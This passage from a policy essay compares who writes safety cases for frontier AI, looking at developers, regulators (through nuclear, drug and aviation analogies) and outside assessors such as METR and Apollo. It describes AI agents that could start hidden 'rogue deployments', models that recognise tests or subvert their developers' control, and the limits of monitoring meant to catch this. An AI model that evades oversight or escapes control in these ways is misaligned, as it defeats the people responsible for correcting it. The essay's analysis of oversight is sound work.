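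By then Anthropic had announced better terms in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It said it had begun to give a METR team the kind of access employees have, because it could not publish everything relevant to safety. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on this access. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

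SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic had set the threshold at twice the pace of progress before AI accelerated it. The company said its models had not reached this point, but that it was less confident of this than before. It had also revised the threshold since February. An author who both sets the threshold and measures the result has two chances to influence the answer, which matters even if the revision was proper. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers could not fully judge the disagreement. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

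METR's repeated agreement is some evidence that Anthropic's overall conclusions were reasonable, but it is weaker than it looks. METR saw much of the same information, depended on Anthropic for access, and could not test the ratings against outcomes because catastrophes are so rare. The specific faults METR found are more informative, because they show that a developer with strong safety staff, writing for publication and expecting an expert reviewer, could still publish a section that didn't support its own conclusion.

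METR's reviews of the pilot and of Opus 4.6 also came later than Buhl and colleagues had proposed. Anthropic had already released the models, so the reviews could improve the next report but not affect the releases.

### OpenAI's safety cases

OpenAI has tied its safety cases more closely to decisions. Its September 2026 guidelines dealt with training runs. By 18 November, when it published *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model could move from research to use by staff, and again before release. Anthropic also reviews models before its staff can use them, but its published reports come out every few months and describe the models it has at the time.

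A safety case required before a decision is more likely to change it. Its author is also under more pressure, because a team is waiting to use the model. OpenAI's procedure has similar timing to the offshore one, but the company still accepts its own cases.

OpenAI introduced these rules after a research model gained limited access to the internet and the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. OpenAI now runs frontier training with no live internet connection, and it says a central system can halt a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

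Cotra complains that most of what AI companies say about losing control of their models is too vague for anyone to verify or disprove. The 35-second claim is an exception, because an outsider with access could order a halt and time it. No similar test exists for the claim that a model has no hidden motives, so readers still depend heavily on the developer's judgement for that part of a safety case.

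## Having the regulator write the case

A government regulator earns nothing when a developer releases a model, so it lacks the commercial stake that can distort a company's own safety case. It can take over some or all of the writing. At the least, it writes rules and leaves companies to comply, as the British government did for offshore oil and gas before 1988. It can also write its own evaluation alongside the company's case, as American nuclear and drug regulators do. Regulators rarely write the whole case, and nobody appears to have proposed this for frontier AI.

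### A nuclear permit, step by step

TerraPower, an American company, plans to run a sodium-cooled reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming. NRC's *Staff's Statement in Support of the Uncontested Hearing* (2025) describes most of the route to its construction permit:

1. Before applying, TerraPower sent NRC staff reports on individual technical topics. The staff wrote an evaluation of each and attached conditions to its use.
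2. In March 2024 TerraPower applied for the permit. The application included a preliminary safety analysis report, which is the company's own argument that the plant can be safe. In May the staff accepted the application for detailed review.
3. The staff questioned TerraPower in an audit. The company answered, revised its report and put further information on the formal record.
4. The staff drafted a safety evaluation, a separate document containing their own findings.
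5. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a permanent panel of experts, heard from TerraPower and the staff in October and November 2025. It supported the permit.
6. The staff finished their evaluation that November. The commissioners who head the NRC then held a hearing, which the law requires even if nobody objects, on whether the staff's work justified a permit. They authorised it in March 2026.

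TerraPower wrote and owned its safety analysis throughout. The regulator's staff had to explain in their own words why they believed each finding, which is harder than reading a company's argument and not objecting.

The staff's judgement was more independent than their evidence, most of which came from TerraPower. The company had chosen which accidents to analyse using a method written by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, and endorsed by the NRC. It is unclear how much analysis the staff did themselves. The statement to the commissioners says the staff "performed the preliminary analysis" of the plant's design and performance, but in an earlier draft of the safety evaluation, which was not an official position, NRC staff wrote that they had "considered" an analysis prepared by the applicant.

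A regulator that writes the case can also leave open a question that the developer left open. Most power reactors have a thick containment building, but TerraPower relies on functional containment, a set of barriers that together hold in radioactive material. Wyoming Public Media (2025) reported that the regulator's staff had not made a final decision on whether this was adequate, because the design was still preliminary. Edwin Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, objected that adding a physical containment after construction had begun would be "utterly impractical".

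The rules allow this delay. A construction permit does not approve the safety of any design feature unless the applicant asks for that, and TerraPower didn't. The company must apply again for a licence to operate, and the advisory committee listed functional containment among the issues for that review. But by then TerraPower will have spent a great deal of money on the plant, and the NRC will find it much harder to refuse.

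The safety review took 18 months, nine months less than planned (Cowboy State Daily, *Full Speed Ahead*, 2026). Applicants pay for most of this work. The law requires NRC to recover nearly all its budget from fees, apart from some excluded activities, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025). For 2026, NRC set its hourly rate at $337, with a reduced rate of $154 for advanced reactors like TerraPower's. If 20 reviewers each spent 1,500 hours a year on an application for 18 months, they would cost the applicant about $15 million at the full rate and about $7 million at the reduced one.

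The polluting plants in Gujarat also paid for their own audits, but they chose the auditor. A reactor company can't choose a more lenient regulator than the NRC, so its fees give it much less influence.

### A document the regulator writes itself

The same permit required an environmental impact statement, and here the NRC was the legal author. TerraPower supplied an environmental report, but NRC staff wrote the statement, which took 16 months. They consulted other agencies, Native American tribes and the public, and compared the project with building elsewhere or not building at all.

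So a regulator can write a long technical document about someone else's project. But an environmental impact statement is easier to write than a safety case, because it only has to describe likely effects to inform a decision. It doesn't have to prove that the plant is safe or tell the operator how to run it. The state's role in writing even these statements has shrunk since 2023, when Congress allowed companies to draft their own under an agency's supervision. The agency must still evaluate the draft independently and take responsibility for it.

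### Reanalysing drug trials

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) checks companies' evidence more directly. A company that wants to sell a new drug designs and pays for the trials, then submits the results for individual patients along with its own analysis. FDA statisticians rerun the main calculations and try others, for instance to see whether the benefit disappears when they change their assumptions about patients who dropped out. The agency's doctors and statisticians write their own reviews, and the FDA publishes many of them after approval.

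Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials*, used these reviews to compare the FDA's judgements of 74 antidepressant trials with the versions in medical journals. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the 36 it considered negative or questionable, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that suggested a positive result. A doctor who read only the journals would have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

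The comparison between the FDA and the journals shows how differently the same evidence can look once someone else chooses what to report. It doesn't show that the companies' applications were misleading, because the companies had sent the FDA all these trials. The FDA knows which trials exist because a company must normally notify it before testing a new drug on people in the United States.

A regulator also sees evidence from competing companies. In 2004 the FDA combined 24 trials of antidepressants in children and teenagers, most of them run by manufacturers. About 4% of patients taking the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% taking a placebo. The individual trials were too small to settle whether the drugs raised the risk. A regulator with test results from every AI developer might similarly notice a weakness in a common safety test that each company had mistaken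 for bad luck.

The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug within ten months of accepting the application for filing, or six months for a priority drug. In the 2026 fiscal year, an application with clinical data cost the company about $4.7 million, and fees paid for roughly two-thirds of the agency's work on human drugs. The FDA can reanalyze the data at this price because companies submit it in standard formats and usually agree in advance what a trial will measure. AI developers have no common format for safety evidence, and there is no agreed way to measure what matters most, such as whether a model has hidden motives.

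### How the Boeing 737 MAX escaped independent evaluation

A regulator that is short of people or expertise may hand its evaluation back to the company. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed manufacturers' employees to do certification work on its behalf. Under a system it introduced in 2005, Boeing selected those employees, and they reported to Boeing managers.

When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, the FAA at first delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to the company. By November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general. The aircraft had new software, MCAS, that could automatically push the nose down in response to a single sensor. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and both aircraft crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

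The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of American and foreign aviation regulators with experts from NASA, reported in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess independently whether Boeing's proposed certification work was adequate. Boeing had made the software much more powerful during development, but the FAA received information about it in fragments. The panel also found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA.

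A committee of the House of Representatives reported in September 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a 2012 simulator session, and had judged the result "catastrophic". Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about this but did not tell the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the authorised employees who replied said they perceived undue pressure.

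Not every official review blamed delegation. A committee appointed by the transportation secretary concluded in January 2020 that the FAA had followed its procedures, and it recommended keeping the delegation system. But the FAA could have followed its procedures and still lacked the knowledge to notice that Boeing's analysis was wrong.

Delegation also saves money. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. Congress kept delegation when it changed the law in 2020, but gave the FAA a say in which company employees could act for it and banned companies from pressuring them.

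This kind of decay is hard to see from outside because the government still issues the certificate, even though the company has written both the argument and much of the evaluation. Readers may trust that certificate more than a safety case openly written by the company, though they have less reason to.

### Objections to a regulator as author

A regulator usually knows less than the company. It can narrow the gap by using its legal powers to demand records and its knowledge of other companies, but it has to know what to ask for. NRC staff could question TerraPower about a design set out on paper. A regulator writing about an AI model would need to know about odd behaviour in early versions and gaps in monitoring, which Anthropic itself overlooked for months.

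Regulators can also come to favour the companies they oversee. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this capture need not involve corruption. Officials find it hard not to defer to companies that know much more than they do about a highly technical subject. Ball thinks a central AI regulator would also face pressure from doctors, lawyers, teachers and other groups whose work AI threatens, so it could be too strict as well as too lenient.

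Regulatory capture is a less damaging objection than it first appears, because the alternative is a case written by the company, which already holds the view that a captured official might lean towards. If the evaluation is published, outsiders can also see where officials deferred to the company. Capture is more dangerous if the evaluation is secret, or if the public scrutinises it less because it believes the author is neutral.

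A more serious problem with having the regulator write the whole safety case is responsibility. If an accident followed, the company could say that it had done everything the government's document required. Its staff would also not have done the analysis that Cullen and Haddon-Cave considered the main benefit of writing a case. Requiring them to adopt the regulator's text would not be enough, as the Nimrod case showed. A parallel evaluation avoids the problem because the company still has to write, defend and follow its own case.

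A regulator that writes the whole case must then judge its own work. Officials who have spent a year building an argument for safety are badly placed to reject it. The NRC partly addresses this by separating the people who write from the people who decide, and by having the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards examine both the application and the staff's evaluation. But the committee says in its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the Construction Permit Application* that it reviewed only "selected portions" of the staff's evaluation. The separation works only if the people who decide have the time and expertise to disagree.

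### What governments write about frontier AI

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government research body, has come closest to drafting safety cases. Its staff and their collaborators have published sketches, which are best guesses at an argument for a particular system, and templates, which are rough arguments for others to complete. A 2024 template, written with the Centre for the Governance of AI, breaks down the claim that a model can't give attackers dangerous help with hacking into smaller claims. A 2025 sketch, written with Redwood Research, concerns a hypothetical developer that wants to use an AI agent internally and must show that the agent couldn't smuggle out sensitive data. In the sketch, a red team makes a version of the model attack the safeguards, and the developer must then argue that the real model would do no better.

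These templates suggest which claims a case needs and how to connect them, which is part of an author's job. If a regulator required developers to use them, developers would find it harder to choose a convenient argument, but they might all overlook a hazard that the templates left out. Developers would still have to supply the evidence about their models, since the templates contain none.

The institute does not seem to want to write the safety cases itself. In *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, written for the institute, Buhl, Hilton and colleagues expected developers to write them. Having government officials write the cases would remove the commercial stake, but the officials would still lack the methods that Buhl and colleagues thought were missing.

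The EU's AI Office has stronger legal powers. Under Article 92 of the AI Act, it can evaluate a general-purpose model itself if the developer's information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts to do the work and demand access to the model, including its source code. The office could use these powers to do something like the NRC's parallel evaluation, but it decides when to do so, and the Act does not require it to evaluate every model before release.

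The US government's testing body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Until recently it was the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In May 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supplied versions with weaker safeguards or none, so that officials could see capabilities the safeguards might hide.

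These evaluations measure capabilities and security risks. The center does not have to argue that a model is safe enough, and a developer does not need its approval. President Trump's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), set up a classified process for testing models' hacking abilities. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, nothing in the relevant section authorises mandatory licensing.

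Under this order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides when a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises the arrangement because the same official helps set the standard and then applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The public can't check the result either, because the administration finished its testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

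American officials also write guidance. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA, recommends ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling incidents in which AI agents exceed their instructions. A developer could cite these practices in its safety case, but would still have to show that it had followed them and that they were enough.

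### Speed and staff

Ball doubts that a government body could keep up with AI. Agencies adopt new technology slowly, and he thinks a regulator would need to use frontier AI to oversee frontier AI. Congress may also underfund an agency even when both parties support its work. Ball's example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls on AI chips but has outdated computer systems and too little funding. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) also refer to the government's "dearth of technical expertise".

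Ball concedes that the British and American institutes had, by most accounts, hired capable people. The 40 evaluations also suggest that companies will trust a government body with sensitive models, though Ball thought they might be reluctant. Governments can therefore build expertise, but the American center's recent history shows how easily they can lose it. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. It had hired and fired one director within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and critics feared that politics could alter or mute its findings.

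The center receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. At the NRC's full hourly rate, that would pay for about 20 full-time reviewers, the same number as in the reactor example. They would have to cover every frontier developer. The center already uses outside help. In October, the AI company Scale published a test of chemistry-related risks it had developed in partnership with the center, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

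Regulators would be short of time as well as money. The NRC's 18-month review of Kemmerer was fast for a nuclear reactor, but Anthropic's August risk report covered newer models than its report from six months earlier. A government that wrote a full safety case at the NRC's pace would usually finish after the developer had replaced the model. A 30-day evaluation fits the industry's schedule much better, but officials could examine only a few questions in that time.

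Regulators would do best to choose questions on which the government knows more than the developer. An AI company can test whether its model answers questions about biological weapons, but intelligence agencies may know which groups are trying to build them and what those groups are missing. NIST's agreements already allow testing in classified settings. Officials could write the part of the evaluation that covers those groups and leave the rest to the developer, including how its safeguards work and what its staff do with the model.

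## Having an independent third party write the assessment

An outside organisation with expert staff and nothing to gain from a model's release could work faster than a government and with less bias than the developer. Until 2026, outsiders mostly reviewed developers' own documents, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports. In May 2026, METR published its own risk assessment, and that autumn Anthropic and OpenAI announced that third-party assessors would work inside their companies.

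### Reviewing a text and writing one

A third party that writes the assessment chooses the question, asks for the evidence and reaches a verdict, whereas a reviewer works through claims that someone else chose. When METR (2026) found that Anthropic's section on automated research did not support its conclusion, Anthropic proposed changes and METR wrote an updated review to cover them, but the argument remained Anthropic's throughout. A reviewer can point out a missing danger, but the author decides whether to include it.

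An assessment can have a third party as its author and still depend heavily on the developer. In September 2026, METR (2026) published a summary of its pre-release evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then edit it, and METR signed off on the final text. Most of the evidence also came from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR had ten business days to run a few tests of its own.

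To write an assessment that deserves more trust than the developer's own, an outsider needs access, expertise, funding and freedom to publish. Access to the finished model isn't enough. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons:

- A model can do serious harm inside the company long before its release.
- Many risks depend as much on the company's procedures and monitoring as on the model.
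- The model may recognise that it is taking a test.

Apollo, which tests whether AI models deceive their developers, adds that tests of a finished model could not have caught a recent incident involving the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

It is hard to find assessors who are both expert and independent. Anthropic says evaluators must understand how tests of frontier models go wrong, for instance when a model only pretends to accept its training. It also says they shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. But few people can do this work, and they tend to know each other. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

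Funding should come from someone who doesn't want a particular answer, and the third party must be free to publish unwelcome findings. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

### How METR wrote its Frontier Risk Report

The most developed example of an assessment written by an outsider is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR wanted to know whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission.

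Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models at the time, including their raw chains of thought (the unedited reasoning a model writes out while working on a problem). The companies also supplied unpublished information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast progress was. METR combined this with published research and its own tests of these models and of public ones.

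METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their unpublished information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report within those limits. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication, then made minor edits for accuracy and added some information in response to their comments. Under the pilot agreements, no company could veto the public report, although some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval.

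METR organised its evidence under means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that the companies' agents plausibly had all three for starting a small rogue deployment, but lacked the means to make one highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

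A developer would be unlikely to make this the top claim of its own safety case. METR was evidently free to publish an uncomfortable conclusion, although it was easier to accept because it applied to four competitors.

METR assessed companies rather than individual models, and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. It considers this much more promising for misalignment risks than the usual practice of assessing one model at its public release, because a company may use a model internally for months before then. The drawback is that the findings go out of date. METR's report came out on 19 May, but its evidence covered the four weeks to 16 March.

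### What METR conceded to the companies

METR described the limits of its own procedure unusually frankly. It said the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

Any company could leave silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its unpublished information. All four stayed, but readers can't tell whether a fifth company started and then withdrew. The option to leave could also have influenced METR, since an assessor who expects a company to withdraw over a harsh finding has a reason to soften the finding.

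The companies could remove or anonymise any unpublished information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal in the report only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It admits that this judgement was subjective, and that some interesting details supporting its main claims were removed without readers being told.

In explaining how its need for good relationships with the companies affected its judgement, METR also says it sometimes left out an unflattering claim because it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. A careful author might do the same without that pressure, but if METR checked unflattering claims more strictly than flattering ones, the report would lean in the companies' favour. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies on capabilities or safety, so the report would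 be little help to a reader who wanted to know which of them was most at risk.

METR stands by its conclusions despite these concessions, and wants future assessments to have clearer standards for what companies must disclose. A reader who commented on the summary was harsher: "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." This is probably right for a voluntary scheme, since METR could not have written the report without access, and each company could have carried on without the report.

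### Assessors inside the developers

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like" access. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge on 12 September. Both companies also joined the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Anthropic, the Accord's signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could keep that pledge while giving them much less access than its employees have.

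Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. It was also working with SecureBio, a nonprofit concerned with biological threats, and the consulting firm Accenture. On 16 November, OpenAI announced arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models.

The table lists the announced terms. Those for METR at Anthropic come partly from two news reports, one in Japanese (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*) and one in French (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). Those for OpenAI's assessors come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and OpenAI's own announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*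 (2026). Where a cell is empty, the parties may still have agreed a term that the table doesn't list.

| Assessor | Access | Payment | Publication rights | Redaction | Dispute procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with company hardware and workspace and almost the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | None, but METR uses free tokens from developers | METR publishes its results; Anthropic has no veto | In METR's October assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information and METR could disclose that it had | |
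| SecureBio and Accenture at Anthropic | Both work as evaluators | | | | |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months; selected models, training data and monitoring records | | Two public reports; remarks by employees only if OpenAI formally attests to them or Apollo establishes the point independently | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI's protocols for the programme |
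| Goodfire at OpenAI | Researchers analyse models' internal workings during training | | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; some public findings | | OpenAI's protocols for the programme |
| METR at OpenAI | Samples of model versions, transcripts and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | None, but METR uses free tokens from developers | | | OpenAI's protocols for the programme |
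| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks; a handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety case documents | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Transluce controls its report, but may not publish results about internal-only models | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information; Transluce may say if this affected its conclusions | OpenAI contact, then executives and a board safety committee; Transluce may also go to the committee directly |

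A company without a veto can still decide how much evidence the public sees, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment. METR could state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Much of the evidence it couldn't discuss had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about it. Readers therefore had to trust METR's interpretation without being able to check the argument, though this is better than having to trust the developer's.

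The spring report had less of this problem, because METR said the report noted any material important to its conclusions that the companies had removed. The October assessment looked much more closely at one company. Deeper access is likely to make the problem worse, because the most informative evidence is often the most commercially sensitive.

OpenAI's restriction on Transluce is more serious. Transluce will examine at least one internal-only model but will publish findings only about models already released. The unredacted findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may act on them, but outsiders will learn nothing from Transluce's publications about internal-only models, which are the ones they know least about.

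Transluce can also ask for more access during the pilot, and will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. A published list of refusals would alert regulators to evidence they might not have known about.

### Complaints about independence and access

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that METR's social ties to AI companies would disqualify it under the rules for financial auditors, and that its staff of about 35 is far too small to oversee a company with thousands of employees. Anthropic can also end METR's access whenever it chooses, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

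The post appeared a month before Anthropic announced its terms with METR, but the complaint about revocable access still applies. Even British offshore platforms have verifiers because the law requires them. The complaint about staff is weaker. Six people can't watch everything Anthropic does, but they could examine a few important claims if they choose the claims themselves.

Other assessors may be less independent. Accenture has a commercial interest in Claude's reputation because it has a large business helping clients use Claude, and it set up a joint business group with Anthropic in 2025. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since the main audience for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. The work could still make training safer, but OpenAI shouldn't cite it as an independent assessment.

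OpenAI's programme also fell short of Altman's pledge of "employee level" access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot much more restrictive than that, and Transluce said its own access was not comparable. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and accepted that the pilot might satisfy the White House Accord, but not Altman's pledge. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

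By early December Apollo was complaining in public. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the full scope of the assessment as "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports OpenAI's response. Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while the two sides were still talking. Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, told Axios that OpenAI had "walked the walk" on safety.

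Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit, sided with Apollo. It wrote in a memo that Apollo got less access than OpenAI had announced, and too little to assess the claims it was meant to examine. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the original terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

OpenAI's announcement supports Apollo's side of the dispute. For the first stage alone, OpenAI promised access to "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints", along with monitoring systems and flagged behaviour. That is hard to reconcile with access to one part of one model's training. Chen's phrase "initial access" may mean that OpenAI intended to widen access later. The talks were still going on in early December, so the final scope could be broader.

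The scope of the assessment matters because of what Apollo is supposed to establish. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that developers must be able to make with confidence. "Subversion" here means a model trying to defeat the methods its developers use to align or control it or its successors.

1. Training did not reward subversion.
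2. Strong tests find no tendency towards it.
3. The model never attempted it during internal use.
4. Monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

Records from one part of one model's training bear mainly on claim 1, and even there they leave out the rest of the training. Claim 3 requires far more. Suppose a company's staff hold 10 million sessions with a model and the model attempts subversion in ten of them. An assessor who examined a random 1% of the sessions would have only about a 10% chance of seeing even one attempt:

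1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.10.

If an outsider found no incidents, that would be weak evidence that none had occurred. Even Anthropic's first search of its own records missed a serious cybersecurity incident. To support a claim that no incident ever occurred, an outsider needs either the company's records or a way to check how the company searched them.

Apollo's main protection is its right to explain publicly how limits on access affected its work. It used publicity early in the pilot, and OpenAI objected. OpenAI's protocols include a dispute procedure, but at least under Transluce's agreement, disputes can go no higher than a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. An outside body with the power to order access would give assessors a better remedy than a public dispute with the company they are assessing.

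### Relying on the developer's staff

Outside assessors depend on employees who feel able to talk, because they can't learn where to look from documents alone. An employee may know that a monitoring system was off for a month, or that colleagues distrust a particular test, and asking the right person can save weeks of searching.

In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the company called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

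The three dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that the way the company communicated about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

It isn't clear from the published accounts who is right. A developer must be able to dismiss someone who mishandles secrets, and contact with an evaluator doesn't excuse every disclosure. But even if OpenAI's account is entirely correct, its remaining employees now know that three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute that involved contact with an outside assessor. Some will probably answer METR's and Apollo's questions more cautiously. The contractors who worked offshore before 1992 were similarly afraid to ask about safety.

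OpenAI's attestation rule adds to the difficulty. If an engineer tells Apollo that nobody reviews a certain monitor's alerts at weekends, Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, such as a log of unread alerts. The rule protects OpenAI from errors and gossip, but it also lets the company withhold confirmation of an embarrassing fact. Apollo may then disclose that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how this limits Apollo's conclusions.

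Clear legal protection for employees would help, like the protection Britain gave offshore safety representatives. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities or to responsible people inside the company, but this doesn't cover reports to a private evaluator such as METR. A law or contract could protect anyone who answers an approved assessor's questions truthfully and follows agreed rules on secrecy. Assessors would also need to interview staff without managers present.

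### Who should pay

METR is funded by donors and takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it uses access and tokens that they supply. In August 2026, METR said it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, about seven times the American government centre's annual budget. Gyges objects that the free tokens are worth a great deal of money, and that some of METR's funding can be traced to Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic. METR received $10 million through a programme of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, which Coefficient Giving had funded. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR but admits having no proof.

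Investors in Anthropic might want strict oversight, so this link doesn't show that anyone influenced METR's findings. Still, dependence on a few donors is a weak basis for permanent oversight, because donors can lose interest and they decide which risks get attention.

One alternative is for all developers to pay into a pool that none of them controls. In the Gujarat trial, a central fund paid the auditors, and the researchers assigned them at random. A similar idea came up in American finance after the 2008 crisis, when critics blamed credit rating agencies for overrating the securities of the banks that hired them. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate complex securities, so that banks could no longer choose their own. Congress replaced the plan with a requirement to study it, and the financial regulator never adopted it.

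Some pooled funds already exist. When the Health Effects Institute was founded in 1980 to study air pollution, the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry were each to provide half its core funding. Since 2002, American listed companies have paid a compulsory fee to support the board that inspects their auditors. In AI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and a group of donors created the AI Safety Fund in 2023, with more than $10 million for independent research. Contributions to that fund are voluntary, and it is much too small to support continuous assessment.

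A compulsory levy could raise far more. If developers with combined annual revenue of $200 billion paid 0.1% of it, the pool would receive $200 million a year. A public body could distribute the money and choose the assessors. Governments could instead pay from general taxation. That would remove any suspicion that the industry was buying approval, but the funding would depend on each year's budget.

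Randomly assigning assessors to AI developers would be harder than assigning auditors was in Gujarat, where many firms could measure smoke. Only a few organisations can assess frontier models, and they specialise. SecureBio, which focuses on biological risks, can't easily replace Apollo, which tests whether models scheme. A pooled fund would therefore have to pay for training new assessors as well as for their work.

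Paying assessors from a pool would fix the problem Gujarat's auditors had, which was that they were paid by the companies they audited, but it wouldn't give assessors access. METR already declines payment from developers, yet it let them withdraw quietly and left out some unflattering claims because it needed their cooperation. Assessors of AI systems also need a right of access that the developer can't revoke.

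### Parts of a case, and who owns them

METR chose the question, selected the facts and wrote the argument for its Frontier Risk Report, but the report is not a safety case. It covers only one kind of danger and leaves out others, such as people using a model to make a biological weapon. It draws conclusions about four companies as a group and doesn't define an acceptable level of risk. None of the companies had to adopt the report, respond to it or change anything because of it.

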